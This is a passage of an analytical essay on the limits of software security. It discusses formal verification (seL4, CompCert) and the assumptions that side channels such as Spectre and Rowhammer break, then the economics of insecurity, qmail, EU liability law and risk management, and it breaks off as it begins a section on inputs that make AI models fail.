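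This doesn't follow, because a proof doesn't have to examine every state, just as it doesn't have to test every input. Spring's own example is a loop that works on a kilobyte of numbers. The memory has 2 to the power 8,192 possible states, but a proof tool can describe them all in a statement about two dozen characters long. The number of states also doesn't determine whether the program can reach a harmful one.

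Spring argues that a program with a network connection effectively has unlimited memory, since it can keep reading and writing indefinitely. But a program that answers every message with "closed" also has a network connection, and it never sends out a password file. Spring's argument doesn't require the program to be useful, so this one counts even though it isn't.

He also blames the halting problem for flaws such as Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read a server's memory. In his view, such flaws occur because a system can't predict how much memory a program will need. But preventing Heartbleed only required comparing the amount of data a request stated it contained with the amount it actually contained. OpenSSL didn't make this comparison, so the server sent back the stated amount even when the request contained less.

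A program can decide whether an input fits a format with a length field, even though LangSec classes these formats as more complex than context-free ones. Spring expects undiscovered flaws in any such format because of that complexity, but he also reports that Microsoft uses formally verified code to read network messages in part of Windows.

Real products may still contain more flaws than anyone can fix, and Spring's advice to patch quickly and build resilient systems may be right. But the evidence for this has to come from searching those products.

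### A program with infinitely many flaws

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) offer a formal proof that software vulnerabilities are infinite. They wrote the Vulnerability Factory, a 622-line C program that starts with eleven deliberate flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and loads a new module with five more, so it has 11 + 5*k* flaws after *k* runs, with no upper limit.

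The proof depends on counting two vulnerabilities as different if they are in different components or have different parameters. For example, module 7 has a 23-byte buffer and module 42 has a 58-byte buffer, and a programmer could fix either without touching the other. This way of counting follows the CVE catalogue, which gives separate numbers to flaws in separate components. But a defender could prevent all future flaws by deleting the part of the program that writes the modules.

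On a real computer, the Factory's counter would run out after about 10.7 billion flaws. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos reply that their proof concerns an ideal machine with an unlimited counter. The proof is correct for such a machine. They then conclude that the set of all vulnerabilities in all possible software is infinite, since it includes the Factory's.

That conclusion has no bearing on whether a particular browser or server has flaws. A program that wrote correct modules endlessly would prove in the same way that there are infinitely many flawless modules. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos say that people may still be able to find and fix every vulnerability in a well-engineered piece of software. They also claim to have resolved the debate over whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, but that debate is about real products.

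### Shapiro's claim about general computing

The philosopher Scott Shapiro argues more broadly that hackers exploit unpatchable vulnerabilities in "metacode", his term for the basic principles that govern all computation. The argument comes from his 2023 book, which he summarises in Next Big Idea Club's *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*. Slashdot's *Is Cybersecurity an Unsolvable Problem?* quotes his conclusion that the same principles make both hacking and general computing possible.

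One such principle is that a computer can store a program as data and then run it. Turing's universal machine does this when it takes a description of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. The Morris worm relied on the same principle when a computer running fingerd executed part of a message as instructions. Shapiro is right that nobody can build a computer that runs every possible program except the harmful ones.

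A computer that can run any program does not have to run a stranger's program. Whether it does depends on who can load programs and on how the existing software handles incoming messages. A length check in fingerd would have stopped the buffer overflow attack on it without making the computer any less general. Some attacks don't need a general-purpose computer. A machine that could only look up files by name would still leak the password file if it didn't restrict which names it accepted.

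Shapiro makes a philosophical argument and does not prove a theorem about particular systems. Much of his case concerns people, who can give away their passwords however well the software works. If the shop's administrator types her password into a fake login page, an intruder can use the password to log in to a server that has no flaws.

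## What a proof of security covers and what it leaves out

A reader can check the filter's fifteen entries by eye. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof about a much larger program, an operating system kernel called seL4 with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof is probably the best evidence that people can build secure software of a useful size. The attacks that have since succeeded on seL4 and other proven systems exploited things the proofs did not cover.

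### Proving something about every input

The shop's login routine has a sixteen-byte buffer at addresses 1000 to 1015. Suppose a corrected version keeps a counter *i*, which starts at 0, and repeats two steps:

1. If *i* is 16, or the name has ended, stop.
2. Otherwise write the next letter to address 1000 + *i* and add 1 to *i*.

At the start of every round, *i* is between 0 and 16. This is true at first because *i* starts at 0. If it is true at the start of a round and the routine doesn't stop, *i* is at most 15, so the letter goes to an address between 1000 and 1015, and *i* is at most 16 when the round ends. The statement therefore stays true in every round, whatever the name. A statement that stays true in this way is called an *invariant*.

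Formal verification builds large proofs out of such steps and has a computer check each one. The result depends on the *specification*, the precise statement of what the program must and must not do. "Never write outside the buffer" is a weak specification, because a server could meet it while sending out the password file. *Functional correctness* is much stronger. It requires the program to do only what a full description of its behaviour allows, in every situation.

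### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel reduced to a few essential jobs. It keeps programs' memory apart, passes messages between them and shares out processor time. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or a service only if it has a capability for it, which in seL4 is a record of access rights that the kernel stores and programs can't forge.

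Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel. The abstract specification sets out what each request does without explaining how, in 4,900 lines written for a proof-checking program called Isabelle/HOL. The executable specification adds all the data structures and algorithms. The third version is the C code. The team proved that each version *refines* the one above it. In slightly simplified notation, the overall result is

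C(*s*, *e*) ⊆ A(*s*, *e*).

Here *s* is any starting state and *e* is any sequence of events, such as requests and interrupts. C(*s*, *e*) is the set of states the C code might end up in, and A(*s*, *e*) is the set the abstract specification allows. The C code can therefore never do anything the abstract specification forbids. Programs running on the kernel may do anything in this model, so the proof covers malicious programs.

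So no request from a program can overflow a buffer in the kernel, crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop. Later proofs added integrity and confidentiality. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved confidentiality for the abstract specification, then used refinement to extend the result to the C code. They estimate that this approach saved about nine-tenths of the work.

The 2009 proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Verification exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a second version of the kernel.

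The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The project is reporting on its own work, but the comparison is good because the same programmers wrote both kinds of code for the same kernel. In the HACMS programme, engineers put seL4 into an unmanned helicopter, and hired attackers who started with control of one part of its computer could not reach the flight controls.

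### A compiler that survived random testing

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. In 2011 researchers tested it against ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers turn the same valid source into programs that print different answers, at least one compiler is wrong.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reported errors in the middle stages of every compiler tested except CompCert. These are the stages where a compiler rearranges code to make it faster. About six years of processor time spent testing with Csmith produced no wrong code from the version of CompCert then under development. Earlier versions had produced wrong code, but those errors came from parts that the proof did not cover.

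One worry about seL4 is that nobody had attacked it hard enough. The compiler tests answer that worry because the researchers ran the same search on all the compilers and found errors in the ones without a proof.

### What the team had to assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions for the result to hold. A short piece of assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, has to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The processor has to work as its manual describes. Devices such as network cards, which can often write to memory without going through the processor, must be absent or behave properly. The kernel's own use of memory also has to follow a certain pattern, and at this point the project asks readers to trust that the team identified all the necessary conditions, because the proof checker does not force it to.

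For some processors, the team no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct. Automatic tools now prove that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so they would detect a faulty or malicious compiler such as Thompson's.

The proofs also cover only particular configurations. The seL4 project lists the multicore version of the kernel as unverified, and people have found defects in it. Running the kernel on an ordinary multicore phone chip could therefore mean giving up the proof or using only one core.

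### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that breaks confidentiality on most modern processors. Fetching data from main memory is slow, so while a processor waits for a value, it predicts the result of the next check and keeps running, which is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

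Suppose a program has a table of 16 entries and lets strangers ask about any of them. It checks that the requested position is below 16, reads the value there, and uses the value to look something up in a second table, which the attacker can also read. An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker asks for position 5,000, where the program happens to keep a secret byte with the value 97.
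3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the secret byte and fetches entry 97 of the second table into the cache.
4. The check fails. The processor discards its work and the program refuses the request.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries in the second table. Entry 97 arrives fastest, so the secret byte is 97.

The check in this program is correct. A proof that the program never returns anything beyond position 15 would also be correct, because the secret leaks through a side channel rather than in the program's output.

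Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* acknowledged that the seL4 kernel was vulnerable and that one program running on it could certainly attack another. Böhme treats this as an unknown requirement, because people learned only afterwards that seL4 also had to keep its timing independent of secrets. That is only partly fair, because Murray and colleagues had already stated that their proof did not cover timing and had argued that nobody could fully exclude such leaks on modern hardware. Two members of the group had also published "Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It" in September 2017. The group knew about the gap but not about this way of exploiting it, which made the gap far more dangerous.

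Trustworthy Systems has since added to seL4 what it calls time protection, which separates programs' use of caches and similar shared parts of the processor. The group found that it generally works on simpler or somewhat older processors. The fastest recent ones keep information in places that software can't clear, so an operating system can't close the timing channel alone. The group's paper *Time Protection* therefore calls for manufacturers to guarantee more about how their processors behave.

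### Memory that changes underneath the program

Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by reading neighbouring rows very often, could also undermine CHERI. It breaks a different assumption, that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it.

In the shop's login routine, the four bytes at addresses 1016 to 1019 hold 0 until the customer gives the right password. Somebody could prove that the program changes them only then. But if any one of their 32 bits flips, the stranger gets in, even though the computer has carried out every instruction correctly.

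Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits too, and the seL4 project says that no proof about software can prevent this. Cosmic rays hit at random, but a Rowhammer attacker tries to flip a useful bit. The attacker has to make the machine read the right rows of memory fast enough, usually by running a program on it, so the attack is more relevant to a rented cloud server than to a computer that runs only its owner's software.

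### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Some assumptions fail for much more ordinary reasons. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two designs for small processors with *enclaves*, protected areas that other software on the chip can't read or change. Both designs had security proofs, but Bognar and colleagues identified nine assumptions and showed how to attack the designs through each one.

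For example, one assumption was that the wires for a device's memory requests carry the whole address. If they carry only part of it, the protective circuit may check a different address from the one the device reaches. Another was that all the components use encryption keys of the same length. An engineer who thought to check either assumption could have done so in an afternoon.

CompCert had a similar problem. Kang and colleagues found that an assumption in its proof was false in practice, so a program compiled with CompCert could compute an unexpected result.

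In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues looked systematically for this kind of failure in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the operating system and the network, and the others were in the specifications and in the tools that checked the proofs.

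### Böhme's general theory

Böhme argues that these failures are examples of limits that apply to every method of analysis. His theory also covers testing, the undecidability results and economic incentives, but five of its points directly concern proofs.

| Limit | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown properties | Nobody thought to require something that security depends on | Android's tool for cropping pictures left the cropped part in the file |
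| Imprecise definitions | The formal requirement is narrower than the goal | A ban on one kind of timing leak leaves others |
| Assumptions | Something outside the model is not as the proof requires | The nine assumptions that Bognar and colleagues broke |
| Abstraction | The attack happens below the level the model describes | Spectre and Rowhammer |
| Regress of trust | The tools that check the system may be faulty themselves | A bug in the program that checks the proof |

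The cropping tool came out in 2018, and researchers noticed the problem only in 2023. A picture of a bank card with the number cropped out could still contain the number. Even a sound proof that the tool displayed the right part of the picture would not have prevented this.

Writing down a known requirement is also hard, and understanding a finished proof can be too. Böhme cites a study by Greenman and colleagues, who found that researchers and learners often made mistakes when translating English sentences into a formal language for describing how programs behave over time. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, reportedly needed a week to understand the seL4 proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

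Like Schneier's argument about components, Böhme's theory supports only the claim that nobody can be certain of a system's security. Böhme also treats some of the five limits as more permanent than they are. One of Böhme's examples of abstraction is a buffer overflow in the most widely used implementation of SHA-3, a cryptographic function whose design was sound. A proof that covers the code, as seL4's does, rules out that failure. No proof can do the same for unknown properties, since nobody can prove a property they haven't thought of.

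### Can any proof cover a real machine?

Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot write, in a passage Böhme quotes, that there is "no possibility whatsoever" of rigorously proving that a real-world system can withstand all attacks. A proof starts from axioms and concerns a formal model, whereas a claim about an actual computer rests on observation. Somebody still has to judge whether the computer matches the model, however good the proof is.

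The seL4 team agrees that there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world. But a bridge has no such guarantee either, since its engineer calculates the stresses in an idealised beam and relies on tests for the strength of the steel. Herley and van Oorschot have a good reason not to call a computer "mathematically proven secure", but that is no reason to prefer a kernel without a proof, which depends on the same hardware and may also have bugs in its code.

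De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected to program verification in 1979. (Lipton is the computer scientist who asked in 2017 whether computer security was possible.) They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only because colleagues read the proof, explain it to others and use the result, finding mistakes along the way. They thought program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would do this for a long, tedious proof about a program.

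They were right that few people would read 3,500 pages of proof about a kernel, but they underestimated how much of the checking a machine could do. Isabelle/HOL, which checks the seL4 proof, relies on a small core of code to accept each step, and a separate small program can check the result again. A bug in the checker could still let a false proof through, but only if the proof contained a mistake that the bug happened to hide. The seL4 team considers that very unlikely and advises anyone who is worried to look at the proof's assumptions instead.

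It still matters that people read and debate the specification, because a computer can't check whether it expresses what they want. seL4's abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and the statements of integrity and confidentiality are shorter still. Far more people can read and debate those than could check the whole proof.

### What the attacker has left

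An attacker can search every line of an ordinary kernel, and the hardware, for a way in. With a verified configuration of seL4, the C code that handles requests is no longer worth searching for overflows, missing checks or other departures from the specification. The attacker has to look instead at the assembly code, the boot code, the devices, the system's configuration and the processor.

That list is public, so it helps attackers as well as defenders. But the defenders have much less software to examine than before, and Murray and colleagues say a security review can concentrate on whether the assumptions hold. The processor remains a very large target. In 2023, researchers disclosed Zenbleed, a flaw in some AMD processors that let one program see data another was handling, even across virtual machines. Such a flaw gets past any kernel, so the proof neither helps nor makes matters worse.

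Defenders can also extend the model after an attack. Böhme proposes a loop in which they prove the system secure and then invite people to break it. If an attack succeeds, they work out whether the cause was a missing property, a false assumption or a fault in the tools. They change the formal description until the same attack shows up as a violation, fix the system, and prove it secure again. Böhme thinks this could replace the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered essential.

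Extending the model after an attack and writing a new proof is better than ordinary patching because the proof rules out every attack that the extended model can express, including ones nobody has tried. For example, if Bognar and colleagues' attack through the shortened address led the designers to model the wires, the next proof would cover every address.

But the loop can stop only when attackers fail, which may just mean they didn't try hard enough. Somebody also has to suffer or report the first attack of each new kind. And defenders can't extend a model to cover hardware they don't understand, which is why timing on the latest processors remains a problem.

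### Specifications that can run as tests

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod accept that full proof is still impractical for most software. They want developers to write specifications that a computer can use for both testing and proof.

They start with a specification that works as a *test oracle*, which a program can use to decide whether any observed behaviour is allowed. The shop could add a few lines in the server's own programming language that stop the server whenever it is about to send a file from outside the public folder. A fuzzer that happened to try the request with the dots would then report a failure. The shop needs no special tools for this and no longer has to write down the right answer for every test.

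Developers can then make the specification more detailed, for example by comparing the server's internal records after each step with a simpler description of what they should contain. Testing often shows that the specification is wrong rather than the code, so testing also helps correct some of the misunderstandings that Greenman and colleagues found. Finally, where the risk justifies it, developers can try to prove that the code meets the same specification for all inputs.

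The programme's weakness is that most systems would stop partway. The shop's oracle would catch the request with the dots if somebody tried it, but testing would leave most requests untried. Proofs also need precise descriptions of everything underneath the program, such as the C language, the operating system's services and the processor. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod say building these descriptions has taken large groups many years. They estimate a coordinated effort would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a lot for academic research but very little compared with spending on AI.

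### What AI changes

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a working day per line. AI models could help because a proof checker rejects their bad proofs. If a model writes ten thousand bad proofs and one good one, the bad ones waste only computing time. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe progress on AI-written proofs as rapid, and note that the checker need not contain any AI.

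They give no figures for how much this had reduced costs by 2026, and nobody seems to have published a measured saving for a proof on the scale of seL4's. Klein and colleagues' 2009 figures suggest what the saving could be. They estimated that a similar kernel built with the same methods would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof. If AI wrote the proof with no human effort, the total would fall to two. If it wrote the code as well, most of the remaining work would be deciding what the kernel should do. The seL4 team spent about four months on the abstract specification, which sets this out.

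If a model also writes the specification, it could introduce mistakes that no checker would catch. For example, it might leave out a requirement that made the proof difficult. People would have to read the specifications carefully, and there would be more of them. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also expect cheap AI-written code to make programs larger, which would leave more to prove.

### Replacing today's operating systems

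Some programmers argue that, since seL4 exists and AI can write proofs, people could replace today's operating systems with verified ones. Others think the cost would be absurd. An undated estimate from Trustworthy Systems is that formally verified systems cost $200 to $400 per line of code. Linux has about 40 million lines, so at that rate a verified equivalent would cost $8 billion to $16 billion. If AI cut the cost to a quarter, it would still be $2 billion to $4 billion.

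Those figures are probably too low, because each line is likely to take more work to verify in a larger program. Klein and colleagues explain that an invariant about one part of a kernel can require a proof that no other part disturbs it. If a kernel has twice as many operations and twice as many invariants, there are four times as many combinations to consider. seL4's designers also kept it simple so that they could prove things about it, while much of Linux consists of drivers for devices whose behaviour nobody has described precisely. The proof also has to be updated as the code changes. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the seL4 team had done this for years, but seL4 is much smaller than Linux.

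Few people need a verified copy of Linux. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, proposes using the verified kernel to gain assurance about systems of around a million lines of code. The kernel keeps the parts of a system separate, so designers need proofs only for the parts that security depends on. Murray and colleagues describe running a whole copy of Linux inside one compartment. Companies have started to verify the layer that separates the parts. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod cite Amazon's 2026 account of formally verifying a hypervisor for its cloud service.

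The shop could run its web server on Linux in one compartment and keep the password file in another, with a verified program that only checks whether a password is correct. At $400 a line, a 2,000-line program would cost $800,000, far too much for one shop but possibly reasonable for a supplier with a million customers. An intruder who took over Linux could not copy the password file, but could still read each password as a customer typed it, unless the supplier also moved the code that decrypts customers' messages into the protected compartment and verified it too.

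## Cost, liability and why secure designs go unused

A supplier with a million customers could recover the $800,000 cost of a verified password checker by adding 80 cents to each bill. Few suppliers build anything like it. Some people conclude that insecurity is mainly a choice, and that companies know how to make far more secure products but have little to gain from selling them.

Anderson argued in the same 2001 paper as his bug-finding calculation that insecurity was due to bad incentives at least as much as to missing technology. For example, applications are harder to write for a system whose security depends on a small core, so companies that need application developers don't build such systems.

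### Who pays for a break-in

Anderson's first example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

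Sometimes the loss from an insecure computer falls on someone other than its owner. Attackers can take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a company's website with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who pointed out that people might gladly pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon. Varian proposed charging the networks the traffic comes from, since they could pressure their users.

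Vendors also earn more by shipping early than by making their products secure. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have built their business around it find it expensive to switch, so the first successful product can keep the market for years. Anderson therefore regards "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as a rational approach in many markets.

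### A market for insecure servers

Buyers could still reward security if they could recognise it. Anderson borrows an argument about used cars from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

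A software supplier also decides whether to make a secure product or an insecure one. Suppose a secure web server is worth $3,000 to a shop and an insecure one $1,000, because the shop can expect to lose $2,000 through break-ins if it uses the insecure one. A secure copy costs the supplier $1,500 and an insecure one $500.

| Situation | Price | Profit on a secure copy | Profit on an insecure copy |
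|---|---|---|---|
| Shops can tell the difference | $3,000 or $1,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Shops can't tell, and half the servers are secure | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Shops can't tell, and nearly all are insecure | about $1,000 | a loss of $500 | $500 |
| Shops can't tell, but suppliers pay for break-ins | $3,000 | $1,500 | $500 |

If shops can't tell a secure server from an insecure one, every supplier gains $1,000 a copy by leaving out the security, so eventually hardly anyone sells a secure server. Suppliers then earn less than they would if shops could judge quality.

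Full liability solves the problem without requiring shops to become experts. But if victims win compensation for only a quarter of their losses, an insecure copy costs the supplier an average of $500 in claims, which is less than the $1,000 the supplier saves by not making it secure. In this example, suppliers choose security only if they expect to pay for more than half the losses.

Another remedy is to have experts certify products. Under the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, government evaluators tested products that the government would use. In the European scheme and the international one that followed, suppliers chose and paid their evaluators, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient. Anderson and Moore later wrote that some schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts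 from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

### Digital's VAX kernel

The Orange Book's highest rating, A1, required a formally verified design but not verified code. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation built a kernel to this standard. The kernel ran several operating systems on one VAX computer and kept them apart, as a hypervisor does. Lipner, who managed the project, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small.

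The kernel had problems besides its price. It lacked support for Ethernet when customers were connecting their machines to networks. It also enforced *mandatory access controls*, which label data by how secret it is and stop programs from moving it to a less secret place, even if its owner wants them to. The armed forces had asked for this, but in an experiment with military email, a system of this kind proved almost unusable. Exceptions for trusted programs made such systems practical but weakened the mathematical guarantee. Lipner says it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers would not use these controls.

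Other companies had the same experience. IBM built a highly rated version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting firm rather than keep selling it. The number of evaluated products did grow once American government agencies had to buy systems rated C2, a much lower class. But C2 mainly required features such as file permissions and records of who did what. By the late 1990s, Lipner reports, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products fared no better under attack than the rest.

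The VAX kernel is good evidence that a company could build a product with much stronger assurance than its rivals and still not find enough buyers. It is weaker evidence that buyers rejected security itself, because they would also have had to give up networking and convenient file sharing. The kernel also never went through years of attacks that would have tested its security.

### Bernstein's mail server

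Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematician, began writing the mail server qmail in 1995 because he was tired of security holes in Sendmail, which the Morris worm had also exploited. In March 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) reported that nobody had found one and raised the offer to $1,000. By then, more than a million mail servers were running qmail.

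Bernstein credits a low rate of mistakes and a small amount of code. He had spent years identifying programming habits that lead to errors and changing his tools to avoid them. The 1998 version of qmail had 124,540 words of code, just over half as many as Sendmail that year. He knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole, while Sendmail's notes listed hundreds.

Bernstein's third method, which he thought qmail had used too little, is to reduce the amount of *trusted* code. In 2003 a researcher found that an attacker could take over a machine through the part of Sendmail that extracts an address from an incoming message. Bernstein suggests running that code in a compartment where it can read only the message and output only one address. An attacker who took over the code could then choose the address, but the sender of a message can do that anyway.

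Bernstein rejects the more common practice of giving each program only the permissions it needs. The Netscape browser used a helper program to look up website addresses, and researchers had stopped that program from reading the user's disk. An attacker who took it over could still redirect the user's connections, so its bugs still had to be fixed. Bernstein concludes that limiting permissions "didn't help at all" in qmail. A programmer's blog post, *Qmail retrospective* (2025), answers that such limits reduce the harm, since crashing a shop's website is much less serious than stealing its customers' credit card details. If qmail had no holes, its record can't show whether the limits would have reduced the harm from an attack.

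Qmail did turn out to have a security hole. In 2005 the researcher Georgi Guninski reported flaws that made qmail miscount when it handled gigabytes of data at once. Bernstein dismissed the report because nobody would give one of qmail's processes that much memory. That assumption had been reasonable for the computers of 1997, but in 2020 the security company Qualys used one of the flaws to run commands remotely on a standard installation, where the process it attacked had no memory limit. The attack could not gain the administrator's full powers because qmail ran the affected program with an ordinary user's permissions, so restricting permissions, which Bernstein had dismissed, did help a little.

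Even so, qmail is probably the best evidence that insecurity is a choice. Bernstein wrote it alone in little more than a year, in C and without a proof, and it withstood attack far better than Sendmail, the market leader. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objects that Bernstein compares qmail only with Sendmail and ignores newer rivals such as Postfix and Exim. If those were also much better than Sendmail, Bernstein's particular methods matter less, but there is stronger evidence that insecurity is a choice.

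The guarantee was also narrow, excluding flaws in the operating system, attacks that only stop mail delivery, and the lack of encryption. Bernstein released no new version after 1998, so qmail avoided the flaws that new features bring, but few companies could sell a product they never updated. Most buyers, unlike Bernstein, probably wouldn't accept software ten times slower in return for security.

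### Schneier's prediction about liability

In 1999 Schneier predicted that security would get worse unless manufacturers were held liable for failures. He argued that without liability or quality standards, companies had an incentive to sell the lowest quality buyers would accept.

Suppliers have mostly escaped liability since then, so the prediction can be checked, although he didn't say how to measure "worse". The jump in published flaws in 2026 doesn't show whether he was right, because much of the increase probably comes from better searching. Schneier (2013), in *Complexity and Security*, cited a survey to support his related claim that complexity causes insecurity. Its 127 respondents chose to take part, and it asked about complicated security policies rather than complicated software. He acknowledged most of these weaknesses.

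His prediction was wrong for some important products. Google sharply reduced Android's memory-safety flaws and Apple strengthened memory tagging, though no law made either company pay for break-ins. Both have customers who may leave and the money to plan years ahead. The prediction is more accurate for cheap equipment. The maker of the supermarket refrigerator controller had stopped issuing patches, which left the supermarkets with the risk. Security can therefore improve without liability, but that seems to depend on whether a company has its own reasons to care.

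### What the law requires now

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that they learn attackers are using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The rule also covers products already on the market. It should make attacks more visible, but it does not require manufacturers to build safer products.

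The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of a new product, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings and keep a list of its software components. They will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The manufacturer of a new refrigerator controller could then not stop patching it a year after the supermarket bought it. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

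The Act bans the sale of products with *known* exploitable flaws and requires security appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't require perfect software. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, so regulators will have to catch those who do it badly. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a product is responsible for that product.

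Fines go to governments and do not compensate victims. A separate EU directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for certain harms, such as injury, property damage or the loss of personal data files, if the software is defective, including when its maker failed to supply security updates. Only individuals can claim, so if an intruder copied the shop's password file, the shop could not use this directive to recover its lost sales. European suppliers will pay for some of the losses, but nobody knows yet whether that share is large enough to change what they build.

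The United States has gone less far. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop software companies from using contracts to escape all liability, while protecting those that followed good development practices. Congress has not passed it. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped a plan to make federal suppliers submit evidence of secure development.

### If money were no object

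Insecurity is a choice to the extent that known precautions would prevent it. If a government paid for all of them, suppliers could rewrite exposed C code in safer languages, hire enough people to maintain important libraries, replace equipment that no longer receives patches, and verify small programs such as the password checker. This would remove a very large share of the flaws attackers use today.

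Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod also describe insecurity as a market failure, and note that no single company would gain enough from a precise specification of C to pay for one that everybody needs. But they list other obstacles that money would not quickly remove. Researchers still don't know how to combine descriptions of processors, languages and compilers into one account that supports a proof. Few universities teach people to write specifications, and companies are hiring away the researchers who could teach it.

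Old ambiguities are also built into current tools. One part of the widely used compiler GCC distinguishes pointers by the block of memory they originally came from, while another treats them as plain numbers. Someone has to decide which is right before anyone can prove what a C program does, and existing programs may rely on either behavior.

Some problems would remain at any price, including security requirements nobody has thought of and back doors inspectors can't recognise. The economic argument explains why systems contain flaws engineers know how to prevent, but it doesn't refute the claim that nobody can be certain a complex system is secure.

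### Security as a managed risk

Many people who run computer systems regard certainty as the wrong goal. In *The curse of software vulnerabilities*, Muoio (2021), a venture capital partner who had headed the NSA's Trusted System Group, says that defenders should aim for "better, not perfect". She recommends that developers scan their code automatically, fix the riskiest flaws, and monitor or otherwise contain the rest. She also says buyers should ask what risks a product carries and demand discounts or warranties for vulnerable code.

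Muoio agrees with the pessimists that vulnerabilities are permanent and that developers pay for better methods while users benefit. She leaves open whether her own cheaper methods are worth it for companies that sell software. She makes an exception for the most widely used libraries, where removing every flaw might be worth the cost, but there too the people who would pay are usually not the ones who would gain.

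Managing a risk also requires estimating it. Suppose a break-in would cost the shop $50,000 and its customers $200,000, and a precaution costing $2,000 a year cuts the yearly chance of one from 5 to 2 per cent. The precaution saves the shop an average of $1,500 a year, so the shop has good reason not to buy it. Counting the customers' losses, the saving is $7,500, and the precaution is worthwhile. But if it lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, the total saving is $1,250, and nobody should buy it. Shops rarely have figures good enough to tell these cases apart, and Anderson and Moore warned that people can't manage risks better until they can measure them better.

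Muoio suggests leaving some flaws in place because they are in code that rarely runs, but an attacker can make that code run on purpose.

The risk-based approach works best when losses are limited and recoverable. A shop can reset its passwords, compensate its customers and carry on, and it would be foolish to spend more on preventing a break-in than the break-in would cost everyone affected. The approach is much less useful to an organisation that could not recover from a single theft, especially if the thief is a government willing to spend heavily on that target.

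## Searching for inputs that make AI models fail

An organisation that must prevent every theft may also rely on AI models. Attackers can search for inputs that make a model fail, just as they search for inputs that break a server. Such failures are harder to remove from a model than from a server.

Suppose the shop reads the handwritten digits on return labels with a small *neural network*, a program that computes an answer by multiplying and adding its input with many stored numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network gives the right answers for a large set of labelled examples. A network that reads pictures of 28 by 28 pixels and has two layers of 200 units contains about 200,000 weights.

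A programmer can stop the shop's server from sending out the password file by adding the missing check, but a network that reads a 7 as a 1 has no single faulty weight to correct, because each weight affects many answers. Retraining on the misread picture may correct that error but leave similar pictures misread. Nobody can prove the network correct either, since there is no specification to check it against. A few words were enough to define which page names the filter should accept, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the sevens among the 10 to the power 1,888 possible pictures, which is why the shop trained a network.

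### A small change to a picture

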